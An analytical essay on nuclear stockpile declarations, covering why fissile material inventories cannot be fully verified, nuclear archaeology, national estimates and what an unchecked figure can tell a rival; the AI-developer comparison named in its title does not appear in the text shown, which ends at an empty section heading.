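# Exchanging Unverifiable Declarations in Confidence: Arms Control and AI Developers

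## What the parties declare and what counts as checking it

In June 1995 the United States gave Russia a draft agreement on stockpile declarations, which are formal statements of how many weapons, or how much weapons material, a state holds. According to Fetter's *Stockpile declarations*, the two governments were to exchange in confidence their current totals of nuclear warheads and fissile material, the number of warheads dismantled in each year since 1980, and the type and amount of fissile material produced in each year since 1970. A month earlier, the Clinton Administration's *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (1995) had committed both presidents to negotiate a regular exchange of this kind. Spot checks were a separate item on the negotiators' agenda, and Bukharin and Luongo (1999), in *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency*, describe them as a way to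 confirm the figures only "to some extent". Russia declined to discuss the draft. It is puzzling that Washington made the offer, because it was ready to give a former enemy nuclear secrets in return for figures it had no means of fully checking.

The case raises three questions. Why can't outsiders fully check a declared stock of weapons material, even with the owner's help? What is a declaration worth if nobody can fully check it? Could AI developers exchange similar declarations about how much computing power they have and what their unreleased systems can do?

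### Weapons material and the size of an arsenal

Every nuclear weapon contains a fission explosive, in which a chain reaction splits atomic nuclei and releases their energy in an instant. The materials that sustain this reaction in current weapons are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which arms controllers call fissile material. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons, and chemical plants then separate it from the used fuel. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, and enrichment plants raise that share. Highly enriched uranium contains 20 per cent or more uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium contains over 90 per cent.

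According to *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* (Podvig, Diakov and colleagues, 2017), a typical, moderately sophisticated weapon might contain 3–4 kilograms of plutonium or 12–15 kilograms of HEU. These figures convert a quantity of material into a maximum number of warheads. A state with four tonnes of plutonium and no HEU could build between 1,000 and 1,300 such weapons before it needed more material. That limit is hard to raise because the material is the hardest and most expensive part of a weapon to produce.

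A state's total stock of fissile material limits how many weapons it could build but is a poor guide to how many it has built. Podvig and colleagues put the peak of the world's military stockpile at almost 2,200 tonnes, enough for about 200,000 simple weapons, while the number of warheads in existence peaked at about 64,000 in 1986. This is why the 1995 draft covered both material and warheads.

Another reason to declare warheads and fissile material together is that nobody has settled what a "warhead" is. START I, the 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow on long-range missiles and bombers, defines the word as "a unit of account used for counting", and the US State Department has explained that the treaty never uses it for a physical object. It is also unclear when a weapon being dismantled stops being a warhead. Fetter observes that the ambiguity does little harm in a first exchange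 of totals but a good deal once inspectors have to decide what they are looking at. Declaring the material reduces the problem, because the plutonium remains in the declaration whether or not anyone still calls the object around it a warhead.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a husband in a divorce gives the court a list of his bank accounts. The court can check that the list is correct, meaning that every account on it exists and holds the stated sum, by writing to each bank. But writing to those banks can't establish that the list is complete, because he may have accounts at other banks.

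Declarations of weapons work the same way. Correctness means that what the state has declared is there, in the stated amount. (Some authors, Fetter among them, say "accuracy".) Completeness means that the state has left out nothing it should have declared. The first is much the easier to test, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that every declared warhead carries a tag with a unique number, and that a fraction $F$ of the warheads at a large site are bogus or wrongly tagged. An inspector who picks $n$ of them at random will come upon at least one bad item with probability

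$$P = 1-(1-F)^n.$$

Fetter considers a site where one warhead in ten is bad. A sample of 20 exposes the fraud 88 per cent of the time, and a sample of 30 exposes it 96 per cent of the time, so a team can test a long list in a short visit. But inspectors draw the sample from the declared list, so a warhead in an undeclared bunker has no chance of selection, however large the sample is. An inspector who stumbled on that bunker would have clear proof of a violation, because the warheads in it would lack valid tags, but a state that hid them well would leave few clues about where to look.

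### Verification, transparency and confidence-building

Verification means agreed procedures, such as inspections, for testing whether a declaration is correct and complete. Hafemeister adds in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* that it usually requires a legally binding agreement and monitoring intrusive enough to make compliance highly likely. Under a transparency measure, a state only gives others information, without an agreed right to check it. Britain did this in 1998, when it published the size of its military stocks in a single sentence.

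In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Barth (1999), in *Nuclear Weapons*, reports that American officials in the 1990s used "transparency" for any measure that gave confidence that a declared activity was really taking place, including close monitoring by inspectors. The narrower sense is useful because it separates hearing a figure from having the right to test it, and a rival will value the two very differently.

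A confidence-building measure is any step meant to lower suspicion between rivals, whether or not it limits anything. The term describes a purpose, so it overlaps with the other two. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground- and sea-launched short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges. Both hoped to build confidence, but neither accepted monitoring, and hardly any information followed. The CIA estimated that between 5,000 and 15,000 Russian warheads were due for destruction, and Hafemeister notes that outsiders do not know whether the two sides fulfilled their pledges.

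A declaration is unverified if nobody has checked it, and unverifiable if the available means cannot check it to the standard the parties want. That standard can change, so the same figure may be verifiable for one purpose but not for another.

### What a state can count from outside

States can check on their rivals without the rivals' help, using their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. Arms controllers call tools used this way national technical means. During the Cold War, they were good enough to count missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide, but not warheads.

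The treaties of the period therefore limited delivery vehicles and used a counting rule to calculate the number of warheads. START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so fifty missiles of a type rated at ten warheads would count as 500 warheads, however many they actually carried. As a modest check on the rule, each side could inspect ten missiles a year. The host covered the warheads with an opaque shroud that had a bulge for each one, so that inspectors could count them without learning anything about their design. There were also other arguments for limiting delivery vehicles. A long-range missile or bomber cost the United States roughly ten times as much as the warheads it carried, by Hafemeister's account, and warheads without a means of delivery worried planners less.

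Warheads are too small for satellites to monitor, and their radiation does not carry far. In 1989 a team of Soviet and American scientists flew neutron detectors by helicopter past a nuclear-armed cruise missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. The detectors, which their builders had designed for ranges of 100 to 150 metres, picked up the warhead clearly from 30 metres. Detection at such short range can help settle a doubt about one ship, but it is not a practical way to search a country.

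Estimates of the Russian stockpile were correspondingly rough. In 1992 a CIA official told Congress that Russia had 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000. That margin of error was larger than the 3,500 deployed long-range warheads that START II, signed the following January, would have allowed each side.

Fissile material is even harder to check, since much of it sits in storage containers, fuel, pipes and waste. Independent experts estimated that the world had 1,370 tonnes of HEU at the end of 2014, with an uncertainty of 125 tonnes, mostly about Russia's stock. At 15 kilograms each, 125 tonnes is enough for more than 8,000 weapons. Podvig and colleagues nonetheless warn against dismissing national technical means. Analysts can estimate most national stocks from public data alone, and governments can presumably do better, so a state that declared a wildly false total would run some risk of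 being contradicted.

### Four levels of detail

Fetter arranges declarations in four levels, each more revealing than the one before. When he wrote, no nuclear-armed state had made declarations at all four levels for its warheads, so some of the examples below are illustrations rather than real declarations.

| Level | What the state declares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Totals | Number of warheads; tonnes of plutonium and HEU | Britain's statement of 1998: 7.6 tonnes of plutonium and 21.9 tonnes of HEU for defence |
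| 2. Type and status | Warheads by model, and whether active or in reserve; material by grade and physical form | Unofficial estimates for the United States in 2000: 350 active and 310 inactive B61-7 and B61-11 bombs; 66.1 of 99.5 tonnes of military plutonium in warheads and their cores |
| 3. Facility | The same breakdown for each named site, with site diagrams | The number of warheads of each type in the storage bunkers of one bomber base |
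| 4. Single item | Serial number, location and status of each warhead; mass and composition of each container | One row in a register: warhead type, serial number, present location, date of assembly |

States could add past figures to declarations at the first two levels, such as the number of warheads they assembled each year or the amount of plutonium they produced. The 1995 draft was a level 1 declaration that included past figures of this kind.

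The step from level 2 to level 3 is the important one for checking, because an inspector needs an address and a figure for what he should find there, which a national total does not provide. Washington and Moscow have exchanged level 3 information on missiles and launchers under START I and the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, and those are the treaties with working inspections. This step is much more sensitive for warheads, because a list of storage sites is also a list of targets, and a state whose forces might not survive a first strike has good reason to refuse to provide one. Level 4 would make inspection easier still, since the random sampling described above works best with a register of individual items. Fetter regards level 4 as a precondition for abolishing nuclear weapons, but far too sensitive for the near future.

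### Declaring to inform and declaring under a limit

How much checking a declaration needs depends on what it is used for. Some declarations only provide information. If a state publishes its plutonium total and no treaty restricts plutonium, a false figure misleads readers but breaks no limit. Other declarations are used to judge whether a state is keeping to a legal limit. The parties then treat the first full statement as a baseline declaration, count later changes from it, and update it at fixed intervals, such as every six months in the missile treaties.

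As an arsenal shrinks, an error in its baseline declaration becomes a larger share of what is left. A state with 5,500 warheads might declare 5,000 and sign a treaty that cuts each side to 1,000. Even if inspectors correctly counted the 4,000 warheads it then destroyed, it would still have 1,500, which is 500 over the limit. Those 500 were 9 per cent of the original arsenal, a smaller error than the one the CIA admitted to in 1992, and a rival who wanted only a general picture could have accepted it. After the cuts, they are a third of the state's remaining warheads. They would also allow what arms controllers call breakout, a rapid build-up beyond agreed or expected limits from reserves or hidden stocks.

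Fetter expects others to accept early, voluntary declarations at face value, partly because Russia and the United States held far more than their defence required and so had little to gain by lying, and partly because a later inspection might expose a false figure. The first reason weakens as arsenals shrink, and weakens further under a limit, because a state may then keep whatever it leaves off the list. He therefore thinks it highly desirable, for limits, to verify that declarations are both correct and complete, and for the declarations to be broken down at least by facility.

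A declaration can have legal consequences even when stocks are not limited. In the debate over a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, some experts have proposed that the amount of diverted material inspectors must be able to detect should depend on the size of a state's stock. A state could then get looser inspections by overstating what it holds. Podvig and colleagues conclude that declarations used in this way would have to be verifiable, but that the same figures would not have to be if they were offered only to build confidence.

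The two kinds can also turn into each other. Fetter's plan is to begin with informal totals and move to inspected inventories as trust grows, so a figure first given as a courtesy would become the starting point for a later baseline. A number that was never very exact would then be held to a stricter tolerance for error. In its most recent plutonium account, the United States reported 2.4 tonnes less than its records implied, a gap known as an inventory difference. That error of about 2.5 per cent is small enough for a rough estimate of the American stock, but it is enough plutonium for 600 to 800 weapons, which would matter under a treaty that limited each side to a few hundred.

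## Why a fissile material stockpile cannot be fully verified

The American gap of 2.4 tonnes came out of ordinary bookkeeping. Nuclear accountants take the stock at the start of a period, add everything the state has produced or acquired since, and subtract everything it has used up, thrown away or sent elsewhere. Then they measure what is actually there and compare the two figures. This calculation is a material balance:

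$$E = S_0 + A - R, \qquad D = E - M.$$

Here $S_0$ is the opening stock, $A$ the additions, $R$ the removals, $E$ the stock that should exist, $M$ the measured stock and $D$ the inventory difference.

In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a plutonium balance for the years 1944 to 1994. The opening stock was zero, and the other figures, which Fetter summarises, give (in tonnes)

$$E = 0 + 111.4 - 9.1 = 102.3, \qquad D = 102.3 - 99.5 = 2.8.$$

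At 3–4 kilograms per weapon, the unexplained 2.8 tonnes is enough for 700 to 930 weapons. The same department's 2012 update gave a measured stock of 95.4 tonnes, with 2.4 tonnes unexplained. The 0.4-tonne difference between the two unexplained amounts is itself enough for 100 weapons.

The British account of HEU, published in 2006, has a gap in the opposite direction. Auditors found 21.86 tonnes, but the records implied only 21.64. The unexplained 0.22 tonnes is enough for 15 to 18 weapons. Either the measurements were wrong, or the records understated production or overstated waste.

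A gap between recorded and measured amounts, in either direction, is not evidence of a hidden stock. The United States knows very precisely how much plutonium it has in weapon components and storage containers, but Fetter puts the uncertainty about what remains in tanks, pipes, drains and ventilation ducts at a tonne or more. He finds no sign of loss or theft, and attributes most or all of the US gap to measurement and record-keeping errors, including overestimates of how much plutonium the reactors had made and underestimates of how much left in the waste. About two-thirds of the gap dates from before the late 1960s.

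The gap in the accounts indicates how large a hidden stock they could miss. Nobody reading the books today could tell whether a one-tonne gap arose because an official set aside a tonne of plutonium in 1960 or because an engineer overestimated a reactor's output by that much. A gap of zero wouldn't rule out a hidden stock either, because a state that hid a tonne and also left a tonne of production out of its records would have a perfect balance.

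The problem is larger for HEU because states made much more of it. Podvig and colleagues calculate that an inventory difference of one per cent would be about 8 tonnes for the United States and 12 tonnes for Russia, and 12 tonnes is enough for at least 800 weapons. Fetter expects the real differences to be relatively larger for HEU than for plutonium, and larger for Russia than for the United States.

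### Obstacles to checking the account

An inspector confirming such a balance would begin with the measured stock, but would not have access to most of it because it is in warheads and their cores. Podvig and colleagues think it highly unlikely that any state would let outsiders measure the material in deployed warheads, since governments keep even the average amount per weapon secret. But a declaration that excluded this material would omit what a rival most wants to know.

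Engineers have tried to get round the secrecy with instruments that measure a warhead component but display only a yes or a no, for example to show whether it contains more than an agreed minimum of plutonium. An information barrier, a combination of devices, software and procedures, hides the rest of the data. The inspector then has to trust the instrument. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (2014), a study by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reported that no inspecting party had yet managed to authenticate such a system after its use on a classified object.

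Inspectors also could not add up a series of "yes" results to get the total amount of material. The United States and Russia once worked on similar methods with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world. They designed the procedures to conceal how much material was present, so inspectors could not use them directly to confirm a declared stock.

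Removals are harder still to check, because most of them leave nothing to examine. The United States reports that its nuclear tests used up 3.4 tonnes of plutonium, which is more than the gap in its account. Other governments could compare that figure with the published list of 1,054 American tests and decide whether it was plausible, but they could not confirm it. If a state had used 2.4 tonnes in tests and declared 3.4, it could secretly keep a tonne, enough for 250 to 330 weapons, and its account would still balance. It could do the same with HEU it claimed its submarine reactors had consumed, or with plutonium it claimed had gone out as waste.

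It can even be unclear whether discarded material still counts as part of the stockpile. American rules allow an operator to remove waste from its accounts once the waste is safe from theft, and also provide for adding it back. The IAEA requires that the material be "practically irrecoverable". The Soviet Union left significant amounts of plutonium in the ground at its Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, and the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan ran a programme to secure it until 2012. Nobody has declared this plutonium to the IAEA, and apparently no country includes it in its inventory.

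To check additions to the stockpile, inspectors would depend on production records, many of them more than fifty years old. To audit a single plutonium reactor, they would want the fuel designs, the flow and temperature of the cooling water, and the burn-up of the fuel (how much energy the reactor had drawn from it), as well as matching records from the plant that separated the plutonium. The early programmes worked in haste and secrecy, and experts generally believe that their accounting was poor. British officials who reconstructed the account for highly enriched uranium found that companies had destroyed many early records, because the law required them to keep such papers for only thirty years.

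Even a perfect audit would cover only the sites a state had declared. Fetter considers whether the maintenance of hidden warheads might reveal them. Many warheads use tritium, a radioactive gas that decays and needs regular replacement, so inspectors could monitor the plants that make it and the workshops that service warheads. But a state could service its hidden warheads elsewhere and store thirty years' supply of tritium with them, so finding no evidence of hidden warheads would not show that none existed.

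### Reconstructing past production

Inspectors can estimate how much material a state has ever made and compare the result with what it has declared. Nuclear archaeology does this using physical traces and records at old facilities. The physicist Frank von Hippel wrote about the idea in 1990, and Fetter worked out methods for it in 1993. The approach appeals to the host state partly because inspectors do not need access to warheads.

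The best-developed method applies to reactors that used graphite to slow down their neutrons, as many plutonium reactors did. It works as follows.

1. Inspectors take samples of graphite from various places in the core of a closed reactor.
2. A laboratory measures the proportions of different isotopes in each sample. Over the reactor's life, neutrons turned some isotopes into others, so the proportions depend on how many neutrons passed through that spot.
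3. Analysts calculate how much plutonium the same flow of neutrons would have produced in the fuel nearby.
4. With a model of the reactor, they combine these local results into a total for the whole core over its whole life.
5. They subtract an estimate of the plutonium lost during chemical separation.

Analysts need detailed knowledge of the reactor's design to get an accurate result from the graphite, but they do not need an honestly kept logbook, because the graphite gives a cumulative total. By contrast, *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) notes that estimates from spent fuel ultimately require additional information.

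Podvig and colleagues give several figures for the error. The standard error for one core can be below 2 per cent, but it rises to between 3 and 7 per cent once analysts allow for losses in separation. Elsewhere the same volume gives about 3 per cent for a single reactor and only 1 per cent for Russia's total production. The total can be more accurate than its parts because independent errors partly cancel. If a state had nine reactors of equal output, each with an independent error of 3 per cent, the error of the sum would be

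$$\frac{3\%}{\sqrt{9}} = 1\%.$$

A mistake common to all nine, such as a flaw in the physical model, would not cancel in this way.

Graphite is also the only material for which researchers have robustly tested the technique. They have no validated method for heavy-water reactors, which the United States relied on more than Russia did. An error of 2 per cent in estimating American production would be over 2 tonnes of plutonium, about the size of the gap in the American account. A measurement with that error could not determine whether the missing plutonium had ever existed.

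For HEU, the evidence is in the tails, the depleted uranium that enrichment plants leave behind. Natural uranium contains a trace of uranium-234 as well as uranium-235 and uranium-238. Enrichment separates isotopes by weight, so it removes uranium-234, the lightest of the three, more readily than uranium-235. The ratio of these two isotopes in the tails therefore depends on how highly the plant enriched its product, and can help show whether it was making reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium. The method is limited because samples of natural uranium can differ by over a tenth in uranium-234 content, and because some plants enriched recycled uranium from reactors, which has a different initial composition.

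*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) suggests another source of evidence. Alpha particles from uranium damage PTFE, or Teflon, and those from each isotope penetrate to a characteristic depth. The study measured the heat that irradiated samples released as they recrystallised. This method could detect doses as low as those expected from making enough material for one weapon, and could distinguish weapon-grade production from reactor fuel production. It could help reveal what a plant had been used for, but it falls far short of measuring a state's total production to within one weapon. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) is part of a newer line of research that tries to reconstruct a reactor's history from its radioactive waste.

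Inspectors would combine such measurements with documents. For instance, they could check whether the spent fuel that left a reactor matched what arrived at the separation plant, and simulate the reported operations to see whether they would have produced the reported amount of plutonium. They could also date the paper and ink of old documents to check for forgery, but Podvig and colleagues warn that laboratory tests may not be enough. Radiometric dating did not expose a papyrus in which Jesus speaks of his wife, and scholars came to regard it as a forgery because nobody could establish where it had come from. Inspectors would therefore want to interview the people who wrote and kept the documents.

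Even if inspectors knew exactly how much fissile material a state had produced, they would still have to rely on its own account of much of what it had used in tests, burned in submarine reactors or thrown away.

### World stocks and their margins of error

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, publishes estimates of national stocks. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025, excluding material already irradiated in reactors. Of this, about 1,100 tonnes of HEU and 140 tonnes of plutonium were in weapons or available for them, enough for some 100,000 simple weapons.

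The table shows how these military stocks are divided. The HEU figures come from *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, and the plutonium figures come from the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| State | HEU in or available for weapons, start of 2024 (tonnes) | Plutonium in or available for weapons, start of 2025 (tonnes) |
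|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 88 ± 8 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 |
| France | 25 ± 6 | 6 ± 1 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |
| Pakistan | 5.3 ± 1.5 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
| India | None (5.7 ± 2.3 for naval fuel) | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 ± 0.1 |
| North Korea | Uncertain | 0.04 |

The American and British entries have no margins because they come from the two governments' own declarations, though those accounts do not balance exactly. Russia has published no such account of its military stock. The margin on the estimate of its HEU is 120 tonnes, which is enough for at least 8,000 weapons and nearly twice the combined weapons HEU of all the other states in the table except the United States. The central estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that the Soviet Union made no HEU after 1988, but Friess and colleagues note that production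 for civilian and naval uses continued. The margin for the whole world was 125 tonnes at the end of 2014, so a further decade of outside research has hardly reduced it.

Informed estimates of the same stockpile can differ widely, as they do for France. A 2014 analysis of its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte suggested that the plant was smaller and ran for less time than others had assumed. On that evidence, France would have between 6 and 10 tonnes of weapon-grade HEU, rather than the 25 tonnes listed in the table. The difference is enough material for at least 1,000 weapons.

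Some of the uncertainty is legal rather than physical. The estimate of 88 tonnes for Russia excludes 25 tonnes of plutonium from weapons because Moscow had pledged not to use it for military purposes. In October 2025 Russia enacted a law that, according to SIPRI, may have renounced the pledge. If so, the amount available for weapons rose by more than a quarter without any new production.

Russia's stock also illustrates what nuclear archaeology could add. Besides the 88 tonnes and the 25 tonnes, Russia has 15 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that a 1997 agreement with the United States bars from use in weapons, for a total of 128 tonnes. In tonnes, the errors reported for the graphite method would be as follows.

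| Error | Plutonium (tonnes) | Weapons, at 3–4 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.3 | 320–430 |
| 3 per cent | 3.8 | 960–1,280 |
| 7 per cent | 9.0 | 2,240–2,990 |

These are minimum figures, because the error applies to everything Russia produced and not only to what it has kept. With an error of 7 per cent, inspectors who had sampled every reactor would know little more than outside experts, whose margin for the military stock is about 8 tonnes, but an error of 1 per cent would reduce that margin to about a sixth of its size. Whether it is worth opening the reactors to inspectors therefore depends heavily on how small an error they could achieve.

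### South Africa's declaration

The most encouraging precedent is South Africa, which built seven simple nuclear devices and then dismantled them. In July 1991 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all members except the five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. An IAEA team arrived that November, but President F. W. de Klerk did not announce that South Africa had built nuclear weapons until March 1993.

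In such a case the state gives the IAEA a detailed list of the nuclear material at each facility. Inspectors measure the material and, where necessary, examine the operating records of production plants, including closed ones. Fetter reports that the agency used historical information to help confirm that South Africa's HEU declaration was complete. Inspectors could check whether the production history, the original records and the remaining material agreed. After repeated inspections, the IAEA concluded that South Africa had completely ended and dismantled its weapons programme.

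The inspectors' conclusion about South Africa was still a judgement that its records were consistent with their measurements. They could not observe that the country had no other material, and comparing records with measurements normally leaves some inventory difference, which could hide a small undeclared amount. The remaining doubt was tolerable because the programme was small. If the stock was roughly enough for seven devices, even a 7 per cent error would have amounted to about half a device.

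Conditions in South Africa were also favourable because it had given up all its weapons, so it had no active warheads to shield from inspectors, and it was asking other states to accept it as a country without nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States have large active arsenals to protect, and their production histories are far longer and more complicated.

The IAEA has also come to trust declarations that it did not formally verify at the start. Canada, Germany and Japan already had extensive civilian nuclear programmes when they joined the treaty, and each gave the agency an initial report on its material that nobody planned to verify for completeness. According to Podvig and colleagues, the agency gained confidence in these reports over years of routine inspections. But these countries had agreed not to have nuclear weapons and their programmes were open to continuing inspection, whereas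 a nuclear-armed state would allow much less inspection.

### How much checking would be enough

Podvig and colleagues disagree about whether these difficulties rule out effective verification. Diakov sees reason to believe that inspectors will never establish completeness, and that verification can therefore never be truly effective. Podvig agrees that checking a large stock could take decades and might never be finished, but he sees no fundamental reason why states could not create an effective system. He proposes deferred verification, in which inspectors would have no access to warheads and would check their material only as it left military use.

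The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "effective". For states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of HEU, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Russia has produced about 1,200 tonnes of HEU, so an inspector applying that standard would have to detect an error of about 0.002 per cent. No method described here is nearly precise enough, so verifying the Russian stock to that standard is impossible in practice, even if Russia opened every building.

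In their joint work with the IAEA, the United States and Russia discussed a much looser standard, which would treat one per cent of a state's inventory as the significant quantity. For Russia's 88 tonnes of plutonium, that would be 880 kilograms, enough for 220 to 290 weapons. The best error reported for nuclear archaeology is also about one per cent, so verification could come close to this standard for past production, though not for removals. Diakov concludes that how much confidence is enough is a political judgement.

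Inspectors would also learn from the state's behaviour. A large programme is bound to produce inconsistencies, and an outsider working only from documents could not tell an honest mistake from a false entry. If the state helped to resolve each discrepancy and supplied original records on request, a large deception would be harder to sustain, because every false figure would have to agree with many others. If the state claimed to have lost the relevant records, inspectors would have to decide whether to believe it. Podvig and colleagues therefore expect any final conclusion to rest on a record of openness as well as on technical analysis.

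The process takes decades, and the evidence is disappearing in the meantime. Operators are dismantling old reactors, records are being lost, and the people who could explain them are dying. Wood and colleagues (2014), in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, argue that the work is worth doing even without a declaration to check, because nobody can be sure all fissile material is secure without knowing how much exists. In their chapter on the subject in Podvig and colleagues, Glaser and Göttsche want trials to begin at civilian plants in countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan. Many of these plants closely resemble the ones that made material for weapons, and their owners have fewer secrets to protect.

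## What an unchecked figure can still tell a rival

If Russia declared how much military plutonium it has but let nobody in to measure it, other governments could still compare the figure with what they already knew. In a 2016 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Podvig argues that "the absence of verification provisions does not mean the absence of verification", and points out that some arms treaties had no inspections and relied on national technical means.

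This comparison can expose a lie only if the lie is larger than the uncertainty in the outside estimate. Independent experts put Russia's military plutonium at 88 tonnes, give or take 8. If Russia declared 60 tonnes, they would have good reason to call the figure false. But if it declared 80 and had 88, outsiders could not tell, and the missing 8 tonnes would be enough for 2,000 to 2,670 weapons.

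Outsiders have sometimes estimated warhead numbers very accurately. In February 2009, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals from public sources, estimated the size of the US stockpile while it was still secret. The government published the official figure of 5,113 the following year, and Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* reports that the estimate was off by only 87 warheads. In 2024 the group missed an official total of 3,748 by 40, according to its *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. The later result is weaker evidence because the analysts by then had years of official totals to start from.

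Outside analysts were less sure about retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The 2024 release led them to raise their estimate from 1,336 to about 2,000, but *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1,342. Even for the most open nuclear power, outsiders can be unsure of several hundred warheads in one part of the inventory.

Russia publishes no total for its warheads, but rivals could still compare a declaration with other estimates. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia's military stockpile contained about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated that it was closer to 4,400. A declaration of 4,500 would be consistent with both, but rivals would question one of 3,000.

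### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows what a declaration can add to an estimate. Suppose a rival thinks a state has 110, 120, 130, 140 or 150 tonnes of plutonium, with each amount equally likely. The rival also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the state is honest and will declare the true amount, and a 20 per cent chance that it will cheat by declaring 20 tonnes too little.

The state declares 130 tonnes. Either it is honest and has 130, or it is cheating and has 150. The probability that it has 130 is

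$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2}=0.8.$$

The table applies the same reasoning to every possible declaration. Before any declaration, the rival's worst case was 150 tonnes and its average estimate was 130.

| Declared (tonnes) | Chance of this declaration | What the state may have (tonnes) | Worst case | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4% | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 100 | 4% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
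| 110 | 20% | 110 (80%) or 130 (20%) | 130 | 114 |
| 120 | 20% | 120 (80%) or 140 (20%) | 140 | 124 |
| 130 | 20% | 130 (80%) or 150 (20%) | 150 | 134 |
| 140 | 16% | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 150 | 16% | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A declaration of 130 tonnes doesn't help a planner who prepares for the worst, because the chance of 150 tonnes is still 20 per cent. It does rule out 140, so the chance that the state has more than 130 tonnes falls from 40 to 20 per cent. A declaration of 110 is more useful, because it cuts the worst case from 150 to 130. A declaration of 90 proves that the state is lying, since the rival had already ruled out anything below 110. Averaged over all possible declarations, the worst case falls from 150 to just under 140 tonnes.

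These results depend on some generous assumptions. The rival's original range has to be right. If the state had 170 tonnes and declared 150, its declaration would look honest. The rival also has to know how much a cheating state would hide. Finally, cheating has to be equally likely whatever the size of the stock, although a state with a larger stock may be more tempted to cheat.

The example's least realistic assumption is that the cheat follows a fixed rule even when the rule is certain to expose it. A more careful cheat might declare 110 tonnes whatever it had, because that is the lowest figure the rival would believe. A declaration of 110 would then leave a 56 per cent chance of 110 tonnes and an 11 per cent chance of each of the other four amounts. The probability of the worst case, 150 tonnes, would still fall from 20 to 11 per cent, but the declaration could no longer rule out any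 amount. The next section uses game theory to examine how a state chooses its declaration when it knows how the rival will interpret it.

### Checking the figures against each other

A state that declares its past as well as its present has to produce figures that agree with one another. For warheads, the rule is

$$N_t = N_{t-1} + A_t - D_t,$$

where $N_t$ is the number at the end of year $t$, and $A_t$ and $D_t$ are the numbers assembled and dismantled during it. If a state had 10,000 warheads, assembled 300 and dismantled 1,200, it should declare 9,100. To hide 500 of them, it could declare 8,600 and claim to have dismantled 1,700. A rival could then ask whether the state's workshops were capable of dismantling that many in a year.

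Fetter also suggests comparing historical declarations with archived intelligence. This test is demanding because the declaring state can't be sure what is in its rival's files. Podvig likewise sees limited practical value in a total alone, and wants states to publish the production and removal records behind it.

But a patient liar could spread the same 500 warheads over 40 years, falsifying each year's figure by only a dozen or so. The series would still add up, and no single entry would stand out. Consistency checks are therefore much better at catching sudden or careless lies than gradual ones.

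Readers can also find honest mistakes by comparing a new declaration with earlier ones. When the US government released its warhead totals in 2024, its first chart showed the wrong stockpile sizes for 2012 to 2023, and it had to issue a corrected version. It had already published many of the totals for those years, so readers could check the chart against them.

### The risk of being found out later

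If a state signs a declaration that omits a secret stock, anyone who discovers the material will have proof that the state lied, not just that it kept a secret. An inspector, a defector or a new government that opens the archives may find the stock decades later. Fetter argues that the possibility of later inspection should deter nuclear-armed states from making false declarations, unless they have compelling reasons to cheat.

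Even a small risk grows with time. If the chance of exposure in any one year is $q$, the chance of exposure within $n$ years is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With an illustrative 3 per cent risk of exposure each year, the chance that a lie is exposed is 46 per cent after 20 years and 60 per cent after 30. But the officials who sign a false declaration may expect to leave office long before then. Inspectors would also struggle to prove a lie smaller than the error in their methods, which for Russia's past plutonium production would be at least 1 per cent. A state could blame a smaller discrepancy on poor records. Fetter's exception for states with compelling reasons to cheat is also a large one, because rivals most need to test those states' declarations.

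Fetter's other reason for expecting rivals to take early declarations at face value was that Russia and the United States had so many surplus weapons that they had little to gain by lying. Independent experts lend his view some support by using the American and British figures for fissile material without adding a margin of error. But these experts have much less to lose from believing a false figure than a rival's defence ministry does.

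Fetter's argument also implies that if a state has so many weapons that hiding some would gain it nothing, its rival gains little from knowing the exact number. By the time the exact number matters, the state has a reason to lie. Fetter was writing when Russia had about 20,000 warheads and the United States about 10,500. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) now puts the totals at 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, including retired warheads. The argument probably still applies to some extent to these two countries, but it applies poorly to Britain, which has about 225 warheads. It also covers only understatement, whereas a weak state may have good reason to exaggerate its arsenal.

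### Uses that do not depend on the rival's trust

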